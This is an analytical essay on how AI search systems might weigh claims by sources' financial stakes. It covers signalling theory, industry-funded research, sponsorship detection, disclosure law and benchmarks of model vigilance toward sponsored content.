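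This standard has three gaps. First, it tests whether a model's judgement follows from its own view of the source, so a model that wrongly believed every advertiser was acting in the user's interest could still score well. Second, Wu and colleagues report correlations, which don't measure the size of the discount, so a model whose discounts were all half the right size could correlate perfectly with the formula. Checking the size requires measuring beliefs before and after the claim, as in the purifier example. Third, the formula leaves out competence, and the team lists adding it as future work.

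### Advisers who can lie for free

In the Oktar model, the speaker addresses a naive listener. Game theorists ask what happens when the speaker knows that the listener is vigilant, the listener knows that the speaker knows, and neither can do better by changing their own behaviour alone (an equilibrium). *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) answers this for an adviser who knows more than the listener and whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's. In equilibrium, the adviser reveals only a range in which the truth lies, but can communicate more when their interests are closer.

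Wolitzky (2024) works through a numerical version in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. Suppose a purifier's quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The reader wants to estimate it correctly, and the adviser wants the estimate to be too high by an amount *b*. Each range the adviser can credibly report must then be 4*b* longer than the one below it.

With b = 0.1, the adviser can credibly send only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". A reader who hears the second estimates 0.65, the middle of that range. More precise messages fail because if readers took "0.5" at face value, advisers whose products were slightly worse than that would say "0.5" too. At b = 0.05 the adviser can distinguish three ranges, and from b = 0.25 the adviser can't communicate anything.

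This describes a specialist shop that wants customers to spend somewhat more than they need to but would suffer from a very bad recommendation, not a seller who wants the sale whatever the truth is. Wolitzky notes that if the sender always prefers the same action out of two, no equilibrium is informative. In that case, the maker's 1.09 would fall to exactly 1.

A seller's claims can be more informative when it has several products. In an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that Wolitzky presents, a seller earns the same from either of two goods and tells the buyer which is better. The seller has no reason to lie, and its recommendation raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, a maker's comparison of its own two purifiers deserves more weight than its comparison of either with a rival's. But if one purifier has an even slightly higher profit margin, the maker may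 recommend it even when the other is better.

The theory also assumes that the reader knows how biased the adviser is, that the adviser faces no penalty for lying, and that nobody can check the claims. On the web, the first assumption often fails because the stake is hidden, and the other two fail whenever a company has to fear a returned product or a lawsuit. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats claims that carry no penalty and cannot be checked as one end of a continuum. At the other end, sellers can withhold information but cannot lie.

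### What silence reveals

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who has data about a product. He can withhold any of it but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can see a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. The buyer notices when the salesman leaves something out.

Suppose purifiers score from 1 to 10 in a smoke test. Makers with a 10 will publish it. Buyers then know that a silent maker has at most a 9, so makers with a 9 publish too, to avoid being mistaken for worse ones. The same reasoning applies to each lower score until only makers with a 1 have no reason to publish. In equilibrium, buyers assume the worst about anything withheld, so sellers disclose everything that matters.

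The purifier example already contained a mild version of this. The maker announces "it works" with probability 0.98 if the purifier works and 0.90 if it doesn't, so the maker stays silent with probability 0.02 or 0.10. The announcement is therefore almost no evidence, but silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and would lower an undecided reader's probability that the purifier works from 0.50 to 0.17.

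Milgrom's conclusion depends on the buyer knowing that the seller has the data. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that otherwise sellers with bad news can hide among sellers who have no news. If every maker has run a smoke test and publishes only good results, silence proves a bad result. If half of them have run one, silence lowers an undecided reader's probability that the product would pass from 0.5 to 0.33, and if one in ten has, only to 0.47. A model should therefore treat a missing safety test as stronger evidence of a bad result when the law requires the test than when few companies run it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* likewise finds that the step-by-step argument fails when the receiver is unsure what the sender knows.

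Limited attention also weakens the result. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the seller's facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller reports the *k* best. If a product page gives three of ten pollutant scores and the lowest is 90, the reader should assume the other seven are 90 or below. Selective reporting like this can mislead even when every sentence is true. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, give the example of an investigator with pharmaceutical funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not.

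Weak praise from a source with a stake can even lower a reader's belief in a claim. According to *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021), a listener expects a motivated speaker to present the strongest evidence available, and so takes a weak argument as a sign that no better one exists. Suppose a purifier's maker has an impressive laboratory result with probability 0.6 if the purifier works and 0.1 if it doesn't, and writes "customers love it" when it has no such result. That phrase then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.9, which lowers the reader's belief that the purifier works from 0.5 to 0.31. The same words from a neighbour with no stake would raise it slightly.

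People often fail to discount a claim for what its source leaves out. In the experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing, at least without repeated feedback. Human judgements may therefore be a poor target for training a model to make this discount.

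A retrieval-augmented model usually sees passages rather than whole websites, so a smoke score that is missing from five passages may appear further down the maker's page. The model can conclude that the maker left the score out only after searching for it.

Revealing a seller's motives can also backfire. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) studies a seller who discloses information to steer buyers towards more profitable products. If buyers can see which products are profitable, steering stops working, and the seller may disclose less, which can leave buyers worse off. This result is theoretical and doesn't justify ignoring stakes, but anyone who changes how AI systems treat sellers' pages should expect sellers to change those pages in response.

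### Evidence from industry-funded research

Medicine has the longest record of comparing interested and independent sources on the same kind of question. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) summarises some of it. A 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, which pools medical evidence, found that studies funded by drug companies tend to favour the company. In nutrition science, a 2007 analysis by Lesser and colleagues found that studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely as those with no industry funding to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion.

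The nutrition figure allows a rough estimate of the discount. The tester's probability of a favourable report is 0.80 if the product works and 0.20 if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by seven in both cases raises these probabilities to 0.97 and 0.64. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, so a favourable study moves an undecided reader from 0.50 to 0.60 instead of 0.80. The discount is large, but the study is still far stronger evidence than the maker's bare announcement.

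The estimate assumes that the entire difference is bias. But companies may also fund studies of products they have good reason to expect will do well, in which case some of the additional favourable results are correct. If this explained the whole difference, a funded study would deserve full weight. The right value for this example is probably between 0.60 and 0.80, and other fields may differ from nutrition.

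Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* that a company can support scientists whose topics and methods tend to produce results it likes. The literature can then lean in the company's favor even if every study is honest.

Their own data cover 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. About half (49%) had an author with recent funding from, employment by or collaboration with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. A reader could have identified a tie from the text of only 20% of the papers, about two in five of those that had one. Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. The measure is broad. It includes having written a paper with a company's employee a few years earlier, which need not give anyone a stake in a particular finding.

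Hidden ties reduce the weight of every source that looks independent. If 30% of apparently independent purifier reviews came from people who reviewed it as the maker would, the likelihood ratio of a favourable review would fall from 4 to 2.1, and a reader's probability that the claim is true would rise to only 0.68 instead of 0.80. Honest reviewers lose credibility because of the dishonest ones, and only better information about which reviewers are independent can restore it.

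Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that industry ties are unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. They can't show that funding caused this pattern. If it did, discounting the published claims would not help much, because there would be no claims from the missing studies to weigh against the published ones.

### Objections to discounting

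Logic textbooks warn against the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin. A model commits this fallacy if it concludes "the maker said it, so it is false". The calculation above avoids it, since it never lowers belief below its starting point just because the speaker has a stake. Similarly, Bosten and Kleinberg point out that researchers who have a conflict of interest don't necessarily act on it.

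The objection is partly right, because a discount applies only to testimony, where the reader relies on the speaker's word. If the maker publishes raw measurements and an independent laboratory reproduces them, the reader no longer relies on the maker's word for them, so the maker's stake is no longer a reason to doubt them. That stake may still have influenced which measurements the maker chose to publish. Likewise, a model that has checked an argument should not then discount it because of who made it.

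A vendor's knowledge helps the reader only if it affects what the vendor says. This answers the second objection, that discounting vendors throws away expertise because they know their products best. The maker in the example may know for certain whether A works, yet its announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1.09. A forum user who can judge only by smell might say "it works" with probability 0.6 if it does and 0.4 if it doesn't. That report moves the reader to 0.60, further than the maker's announcement does.

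A model should use a vendor's expertise where the vendor has a reason to be accurate. Vendors usually have such a reason when they state dimensions, compatibility, prices and known faults, or performance figures that a customer could check and, if they were wrong, claim a refund over.

The hardest objection is that everyone has a stake. A ministry wants its programme to look successful, a campaign group raises more money when a danger looks serious, and a reviewer may depend on free samples or on clicks from a harsh review. A model that discounted only companies would therefore be biased towards everyone else. The definition of a stake already covers these cases, because it is based on what the speaker gains if people believe a particular claim. A consumer group sells more subscriptions if readers think that testing matters, but it gains little from naming product A the winner instead of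 product B. A regulator that approved a product has more to lose from news that the product is unsafe than from news that it is noisy.

Agreement between sources with opposing stakes can also be useful. If the makers of A and B agree that A is quieter, the reader can believe it with some confidence, because B's maker would have preferred to say the opposite.

The rest of the objection concerns benevolence. Ownership and payment leave records, but λ is a judgement about character, and people make it along party lines. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* suggests that this can drive political polarisation. Two groups that hear the same testimony can move further apart, even if both reason correctly from their assumptions, because each assumes that the other side's speakers are selfish. A language model could pick up such assumptions from its training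 data and apply them in answers to millions of readers. Developers can reduce that risk by basing discounts on stakes that someone can document, such as a commission, an employer or a seat in the ministry that ran the programme, and by using the same likelihoods for speakers with the same documented stakes and knowledge.

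## Finding out who wrote a page and what they stand to gain

To discount sources based on documented stakes, a system has to find the documents and connect them to particular claims. It can store the result in a *stake record*, an entry for each claim that lists who is behind the claim, who gains if readers believe it, and the system's confidence level.

The best time to record who wrote a page and what they stand to gain is when the search software indexes it, because the software can read the whole page and attach the record to every passage. A blogger may disclose a payment in the first line and praise a purifier in the tenth paragraph. If the page is split into passages without that record, the model may receive only the praise.

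### Building the record

The system starts by splitting the page into claims. Each claim should make sense on its own, so "it removes the most" becomes "purifier A removes more smoke than any other purifier". The system also records where each claim appeared on the page, because a sponsor may have paid for one paragraph of an otherwise independent article.

Next, it looks for the author, the publisher, the publisher's owner and anyone who paid for the text. One company may fill all four roles, or a freelance author may write for a magazine whose parent company makes purifiers. Neither the byline nor the web address would show that connection.

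The system then works out who benefits from each claim. Imagining that readers believed the opposite is a useful check. The maker of purifier A would lose sales if readers thought A was only the second-best purifier, and would have products returned if they had the filter's width wrong.

Finally, the system records the stake as "for", "against", "none found" or "unknown", with a confidence *c*, the probability that the stake exists. The confidence enters the earlier calculation as a weighted average:

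P(statement | true) = c × P(statement | true, stake) + (1 − c) × P(statement | true, no stake)

The same average applies if the claim is false. Suppose a system is 60% sure that the maker of A paid a blogger who writes "A works". If a paid blogger behaves like the maker and an unpaid one like the independent tester, the average probability that the blogger writes this is 0.91 if A works and 0.62 if it doesn't. An undecided reader's belief that A works should then rise to 0.59. It should rise to 0.52 if the maker made the claim, and to 0.80 if the tester did.

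### Three worked records

An imaginary website called Clean Air Guide publishes a list of the best purifiers for smoke and ranks A first. The site's name doesn't match any product, but its legal notice names a company, and a company register shows that the maker of A owns that company.

A blogger reviews purifier A and writes at the top that the maker sent it free and paid her a fee. She also earns a commission from a shop when readers buy any purifier through her links. The fee gives her a stake in A beating its rivals, while the commission alone would only give her a stake in readers buying some purifier, or an expensive one.

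A university tests whether A helps children with asthma. The paper's funding statement and the trial's entry in a public registry both name A's maker.

| Page | Claim | Author and publisher | Owner or payer | Stake | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | A is the best purifier for smoke | Unnamed author, Clean Air Guide | Maker of A, as owner | For | 0.97 |
| List | Filters for rival B cost $90 a year | The same | The same | For: the cost puts buyers off B | 0.97 |
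| List | B is better in small rooms | The same | The same | Against, but weakly | 0.90 |
| Review | A cleared the kitchen in ten minutes | Blogger, on her own site | Maker of A, through a fee | For | 0.98 |
| Review | A is loud on its top setting | The same | The same | Against | 0.95 |
| Review | Every home needs a purifier | The same | Maker of A and the shop | For | 0.98 |
| Trial | Children with A had fewer asthma attacks | University researchers, medical journal | Maker of A, as funder | For | 0.99 |
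| Trial | A made no difference to lung function | The same | The same | Against | 0.99 |
| Trial | 120 children took part | The same | The same | None found | 0.05 |

The record alone can't determine the discount. The main claims of the list and the trial have nearly identical entries, but a funded study is much stronger evidence than a maker's praise of its own product.

### What each kind of evidence proves

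Matching the website's name to the product, as Wells did, is the easiest check, but it fails when the company uses another name for the site. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) once took action against trampoline sellers who also ran review sites they presented as independent. Company registers can expose some of these arrangements because they list owners, but they don't show fees that one company pays another.

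Websites can also describe themselves in code that readers don't see. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for such descriptions, has fields for a page's author, publisher, funder and sponsor, and a separate article type for content that an advertiser paid for. The site fills in these fields itself. If it names the maker of A as its sponsor, that should be believed because the admission goes against the site's interest. An empty sponsor field is weak evidence that a site has no sponsor, since sites that hide their sponsors also leave it empty.

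Google asks site owners to mark paid links with the "sponsored" attribute so that its ranking does not treat them as recommendations. The attribute is good evidence that someone paid for the link, but it doesn't show who paid or which sentences the payment influenced. Some sites use the older "nofollow" attribute on paid links instead, but that may mean only that the site doesn't vouch for the link.

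A system can also follow the links. Sun, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) did this for 2 million YouTube videos in *Turning Trust to Transactions*. Known address patterns classified only 29% of the links. For the rest, an automated browser clicked each link and recorded the chain of redirects, which often passes through a company that tracks commissions. A classifier trained on these chains reached an F1 score of 0.93 to 0.96, against 0.19 to 0.23 for earlier methods based on address patterns. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most true cases with few false alarms.) The affiliate links used for training and testing all had recognisable addresses, so the classifier may do worse on unfamiliar schemes. It also can't detect a flat fee, which needs no special link.

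Competing-interest statements contain what authors chose to report. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a declared interest in 13% of the social media papers they examined, although about half had a recent industry tie. A declared tie is therefore good evidence of a stake, but a declaration of no ties is much weaker evidence that there is none. Some models seem not to account for this difference. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models assessed papers on microbes and cancer, and in many instances they cited a paper's own declaration of no conflict as a reason for their answer, with GPT-5 Nano doing so most often.

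Trial registries are harder to rewrite afterwards, because researchers are supposed to register a trial before it starts. On ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, the "sponsor" is the organisation responsible for the study, which is not always the funder. In the purifier trial, the university would be the sponsor and the maker would appear as a "collaborator", so a system that read only the sponsor field would miss the maker's stake. The registry also lists the planned measurements. If the researchers planned to count school absences and the paper never mentions them, a system can infer that the result was unfavourable, as Milgrom's buyers do when a seller withholds information.

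One advantage of payment registers is that the payer files the report. The US Open Payments database lists what makers of drugs and medical devices pay doctors and teaching hospitals, so a doctor can't hide a fee by leaving it out of a paper. But the database doesn't cover bloggers or most laboratory scientists, and a company that sells only household purifiers would normally have nothing to file.

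Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attach a signed statement to a file. The signing software computes a digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a certificate that identifies the signer. If anyone changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. This proves who signed that version, but not why they made it or whether it is true, so an advertisement from the maker of A can carry valid credentials. Credentials can help by tying a press release to the maker, which makes it easier to recognise ten reprints as one source. Missing credentials prove nothing, because most files have none and anyone can strip them.

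### Detecting advertisements from the text

When there is no more outside evidence to use, a system can check the page's wording for signs of advertising. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) reports that fixed rules are precise on explicit signs such as "#ad" or a coupon code but work less well on implicit ones. Trained classifiers do better, at least until advertisers change their style.

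Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, tested this on AI search engine answers with ads inserted by language models. The team trained seven detectors on one set of ads, then had models rewrite the 1,904 test ads in new styles, each either overt or covert and either emotional or rational. A covert, rational ad might mention a product as one option among several and give factual reasons for choosing it.

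| Detector | Share of ads found, original style | Lowest share found in any new test |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labelling each word or word fragment | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| MiniLM, judging pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, using word lists | 91.4% | 43.0% |

These percentages probably don't carry over to web pages. A model had added each ad to a finished answer, so a detector could use the contrast with the neutral text around it. A product maker's page may have no neutral text. The ranking of styles is more likely to carry over. Covert ads were harder to detect than overt ones in all 28 comparisons, significantly so in 26, and rational ads were usually harder to detect than emotional ones. This suggests that self-promotional lists may be hard to detect, because they typically present the publisher's product as one option among several and give reasons.

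Finding the exact words of an ad was also harder than detecting that an answer contained one. ModernBERT's F1 for marking the product, the advertiser and the rest of the ad was 0.80 for ads in the original style and 0.69 for covert, rational ads written by newer models. A stake record has to locate sponsored text this precisely if only one paragraph of a page is sponsored.

Even a perfect ad detector would solve only part of the problem. Because it detects attempts to sell, it might flag the filter's dimensions along with the boast, and it would probably miss a soberly written trial that the maker had funded.

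### Asking the audience

Viewers can report sponsorships that creators don't disclose. The browser extension SponsorBlock skips sponsored segments in YouTube videos, using start and end times that its users submit and vote on. These users want to avoid the advertising, so they have little reason to hide it.

Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues (2026), in *ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026*, collected 3,360 sponsored segments from videos likely to reach children and teenagers. In July 2026, 45.5% of the videos lacked YouTube's "Includes paid promotion" label. That figure overstates how often sponsorship was hidden, because a speaker may name the sponsor aloud. GPT-5.4, which labelled the data, found no disclosure in the transcript, description or YouTube label in about 15% of cases.

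Models agree much more often on what a segment sells than on whether its disclosure is adequate. GPT-5.6-luna relabelled 504 of the segments, and its label for the type of offer matched GPT-5.4's in 94.4% of them. But of the 118 segments whose disclosure GPT-5.4 had labelled inadequate, GPT-5.6-luna gave the same label to only 20.

The competition built on this data had a similar result. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the system that scored highest on two of the three tasks, with an F1 of 0.82 for product categories and 0.65 for legal risks. Both scores measure agreement with GPT-5.4's labels, so the legal-risk score partly reflects how unstable those labels are. That instability matters less for a stake record, which depends more on the product and the payer than on a legal verdict.

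The dataset can't be used to measure how well a system detects sponsorship, because every segment in it is sponsored, so a detector that labeled every video as sponsored would get a perfect score.

### Extracting conflicts of interest from papers

The simplest way to find conflicts of interest in research is to look at where the authors work. Bosten and Kleinberg searched affiliations for company names and abbreviations such as "GmbH" and found at least one industry author on 27.65% of 58,687 papers about language technology. The method takes little work and is easy to check, but it misses grants, consulting fees and past jobs.

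Funding usually appears in the acknowledgements, where software has to tell a funder from a university or a helpful colleague. In *Embedding Models for Supervised Automatic Extraction and Classification of Named Entities* (2023), a model trained to make these distinctions reached an F1 of 0.98 for individuals but only 0.71 for funders. About a third of the names it extracted as funders were wrong. Current language models probably read acknowledgements better, but they can't extract a tie the authors left out.

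Searching other records turns up only some of the missing ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public funding data with the CVs of academics who had edited the social media papers. The public data showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The sample was small, with a plausible range of 5% to 25%, but even at the top of that range a search would miss three in four of those years. Finding no ties is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

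Editors also matter because they help decide what a journal publishes. Editors with recent industry ties handled 35% of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published papers disclosed those ties. A record that lists only the authors and the funder would omit them.

### What disclosure law requires

Since October 2024, the US Consumer Review Rule has prohibited a business from presenting a site it controls as an independent reviewer of products that include its own. According to the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a site that ranks a type of product must disclose if a maker or seller of that product controls it. The disclosure must be unavoidable and easy to notice and understand, so a notice behind a link is not enough.

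Disclosure doesn't always make such a site legal. FTC staff advise that if a seller's ranking site expressly claims to be independent, a notice of ownership cannot correct the false claim. If the site only implies independence, whether the notice is enough depends on the overall impression the site gives. Clean Air Guide could therefore break the rule even with an honest notice at the top. A list under the maker's own logo may not imply independence at all, so the finding that only 16% of self-promotional lists clearly disclose the vendor doesn't show that the other 84% are illegal.

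The rule mostly doesn't cover paid influencers, who fall under an older law, the FTC Act. Under that law, hiding a tie to a brand can be deceptive. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation of the rule. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes warning letters to ten companies in December 2025 as the first coordinated action.

European Union law likewise requires that audiences be able to recognise advertising, and Bertaglia and colleagues note that a disclosure clear to adults may be inadequate for children. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. The act would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU proposes Digital Fairness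 Act to protect online shoppers* reports that influencers would also have to disclose more. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to approve the proposal.

Compliance with existing disclosure rules is poor. ICPEN's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities* reports that European authorities checked 576 influencers and found that 97% had posted commercial content, but only one in five systematically disclosed it. A 2018 study by Mathur and colleagues, summarised by Steigerwald and colleagues, found disclosures on about 10% of affiliate content on YouTube and Pinterest.

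Sun and colleagues also found that most videos with affiliate links fell short of FTC standards. They found much higher compliance where YouTube's shopping feature automatically added the words "Earns commission", partly because they counted every such label as compliant. Automatic labels still have the advantage of not depending on the creator's honesty.

All these laws protect human readers. A banner that is obvious to them may be an image, and software that extracts only the page's text will miss it.

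### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change what advisers say. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a better look gave them a figure. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

Advisers exaggerated when they were paid for getting others to guess high, and they exaggerated more when the guessers knew about the payment. The guessers did discount the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were less accurate than when the payment was secret. The advisers may have inflated their figures because they expected a discount, or they may have felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the listener had been warned.

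The effect of disclosure depends on whether advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest were more likely to do so when they would have to disclose it. A blogger reviewing a product may be able to refuse the maker's fee, but the maker can't avoid having a stake in its own product.

Both studies concern human advisers and listeners, but the first suggests a weakness in any fixed discount. If a model always subtracted one star from a sponsored rating, sponsored reviewers could add one. A safer system would estimate the likelihood ratio from what reviewers with disclosed sponsors write, and update it when their behaviour changes. If they begin to praise everything, the ratio falls to 1 and further exaggeration gains them nothing.

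### How trusting silence rewards concealment

Suppose a system treats every review without a disclosure as independent. If a paid reviewer writes "A works" and discloses her fee, an undecided reader's probability that A works rises to 0.52, the same as if the maker had said it. If she leaves out the disclosure, it rises to 0.80. The system therefore penalises honesty, and reviewers who notice this will stop disclosing.

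A better system accounts for how often reviewers who disclose no payment have been paid. Steigerwald and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate by Zarei and colleagues that, among the influencers they studied, 17.7% of posts without a sponsorship declaration were sponsored. If *c* is 0.177, a review with no disclosure moves the reader's estimate to 0.72, so a paid reviewer still gains 20 points by hiding the fee.

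Detecting hidden payments reduces the gain from concealing them but doesn't easily remove it. If the system treats caught reviewers the same as those who disclosed, concealment never leaves them worse off than disclosure. If it gives a caught review no weight, the reader stays at 0.50, only 2 points below the result of honest disclosure. In this example, the system would therefore have to catch about 93% of hidden payments before reviewers stopped gaining from concealment.

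A system would deter concealment more effectively if it penalized publishers beyond the single claim, for example by giving less weight to their other recommendations. But mistakes would then do more harm, because a false match between two companies with similar names would discredit an honest reviewer on every page she writes. The system could reserve the wider penalty for publishers whose concealment a regulator or court has established, as the FTC's case against the trampoline sellers might have allowed.

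## Checking whether a model notices motives

A record of who stands to gain from a claim is useless if the model ignores it. Wu and colleagues built the closest test of whether models adjust to a speaker's motives, a benchmark based on the rational model of vigilance. Its three experiments range from a guessing game to real YouTube sponsorships. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

### Advice and spying

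Watson and Morgan designed the guessing game for people. Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more are blue than yellow. Player 1 gets easy pictures, and Player 2 gets harder ones with the same answers. After a first guess, Player 2 sees a number and may revise. The number is either advice that Player 1 chose to send or Player 1's actual answer, which Player 2 has "spied". In the cooperative version, both players earn money if either is right. In the competitive version, only the player with more correct answers earns anything.

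A vigilant player should move further towards a spied answer than towards advice, because an adviser may lie, while nobody chose the spied answer to persuade. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet play both roles, and both models moved further for spied answers, as people do. They also moved further when the game was cooperative, and the payoffs affected them more than they affect people. The pattern held with other shapes and colours.

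The instructions made this fairly easy because they emphasized to Player 2 that advice does "not have to be honest" and that spying always shows the real guess. The result shows that models can act on a warning, but not that they would detect the danger without one.

When the models reasoned step by step before revising, they moved more than 60% of the way towards Player 1's number in three of four cases. People moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards spied answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can inflate trust, but the evidence is thin. Player 1 had the easier pictures and the models' first guesses were wrong more than half the time, so a large move may have been correct, at least towards a spied answer. People are also a doubtful standard for comparison. *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, a report on the game with human players,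 starts from the observation that people often make too little use of what others know.

### Four speakers and four payments

The second experiment gave ten models the credit card, house and medical stories from the human study. Each story combined four speakers with four payments. In the house story, the speaker was an estate agent found online, a recommended agent, a friend or the buyer's mother, and the commission ranged from 1% to 20% of the price. In the medical story, a doctor had received between nothing and $10,000 from the maker of the drug they were prescribing.

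For each of the 16 combinations, the language model rated the offer from 0 (much worse than the alternatives) to 100 (much better). In separate conversations, it gave the trust and incentive ratings that the rational model uses to predict each offer rating. The main result is the correlation between those predictions and the language model's actual offer ratings. Wu and colleagues also compared the offer ratings with people's.

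| Language model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| o1 | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.608 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.349 | 0.550 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.326 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.288 | 0.266 |

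The top four models resembled people even more than they resembled the rational model. This is partly a concern, because people may discount paid advice too much, and a model trained on human writing could have learned to do the same.

The three reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) did worse than the top four. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.793 when the prompt cast the model as the customer, but −0.141 when a user described the situation and asked for the model's opinion. A search assistant is always in the second position. However, the reasoning models ran only 10 times per condition, compared with 40 or 80 for the others, and the team capped their output at 750 tokens (word fragments). If that limit included the reasoning, it may have cut some of it short, which could explain part of the deficit.

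A much cruder rule, "benevolence minus incentive", could also produce high correlations in this experiment. In the human data, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* found a correlation of 0.85 between the rule's predictions and the rational model's. The second human study separated the two by using stories in which a high payment was also good news for the listener. In one, the highest commissions were for good houses that the owners had to sell quickly at a discount. In another, a drug company paid doctors according to how well their earlier patients had done.

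Wu and colleagues did not give language models these versions. A model that had only learned to discount anyone who gets paid would do well on the stories they used, but it would also over-discount a doctor whose pay depended on curing people.

The format also helped, because the model rated all 16 combinations in one conversation, where only the speaker and the payment changed from question to question. A user's question about air purifiers doesn't contain that hint.

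### Real sponsorships

For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 random YouTube videos from the SponsorBlock database. GPT-4o rewrote each sponsored segment without brand or product names, so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge of, say, NordVPN. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B then received each video's title, the channel's name and description, and the rewritten segment, and rated the product against its alternatives.

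As before, the models gave the other two ratings, how good the deal was for the YouTuber and how much the YouTuber cared about viewers, in separate conversations. The question about caring left out the sponsored segment, so the models judged the channel without seeing what it was selling.

The correlations with the rational model collapsed. Across the 12 combinations of model, role and prompting style, they ranged from −0.011 to 0.190.

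The team then added one sentence to the prompts. It told the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". The correlation rose in all 12 combinations, significantly so in eight. These are the six in which the model was advising a user:

| Language model and prompting style | Original prompt | With the added sentence |
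|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | −0.006 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 0.008 | 0.143 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct answer | 0.119 | 0.283 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step-by-step reasoning | 0.190 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, direct answer | 0.098 | 0.126 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, step-by-step reasoning | 0.032 | 0.152 |

The prompt's wording affected the results. When GPT-4o answered a user directly, the correlation was 0.232 with a prompt about whether the recommendation might be biased and −0.010 with one about the speaker's likely goals. In one of the four GPT-4o settings, though, the question about goals did slightly better than the original sentence.

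Even the best correlation, 0.312, is weak, because it means the rational model explains about 10% of the variation in the product ratings. The team also added the sentence to all three questions, so it may have changed the trust and incentive ratings as well as the product ratings. The three sets of answers became more consistent with one another, but not necessarily more accurate.

### What a low correlation means

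The YouTube benchmark only measures a model's consistency with its own ratings, and nobody tested the 300 products to see which were good, so the result doesn't prove that models fall for advertising. A model would show no correlation if it either believed every advertisement or dismissed them all, because its ratings would not reflect the differences between channels. A model might also score low because it judged a meal kit by the price and ingredients in the transcript, which could be a sensible approach. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models may have used evidence of competence, which the rational model leaves out.

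The narrower range of speakers in the YouTube experiment would also lower the correlation by itself. Every speaker there is a YouTuber with a sponsor, whereas the credit card story covers a wide range of speakers and bonuses. If a model gives the YouTubers similar trust and incentive ratings, the rational model predicts similar product ratings for all of them, and small irregularities can hide any relationship.

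There is a hint of this in the team's comparison of short and long transcripts. With the added sentence in place, the rational model fitted the shortest quarter of transcripts better than the longest quarter in 10 of 12 comparisons. For GPT-4o's direct answers in the first-person role, the correlation was 0.386 on short transcripts and −0.001 on long ones. Six of the 24 correlations, including both in each of the other two comparisons, were zero to at least fourteen decimal places. Real ratings almost never produce such exact zeros, so the rational model had probably predicted the same rating for every video in those groups. If so, those six correlations don't measure how vigilant the language model was.

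Wu and colleagues conclude that extra text distracts models from the speaker's motives. This is plausible, but long advertisements may differ from short ones in other ways, such as the type of product or channel. A cleaner test would be to pad one advertisement with neutral text.

### From sponsored segments to search results

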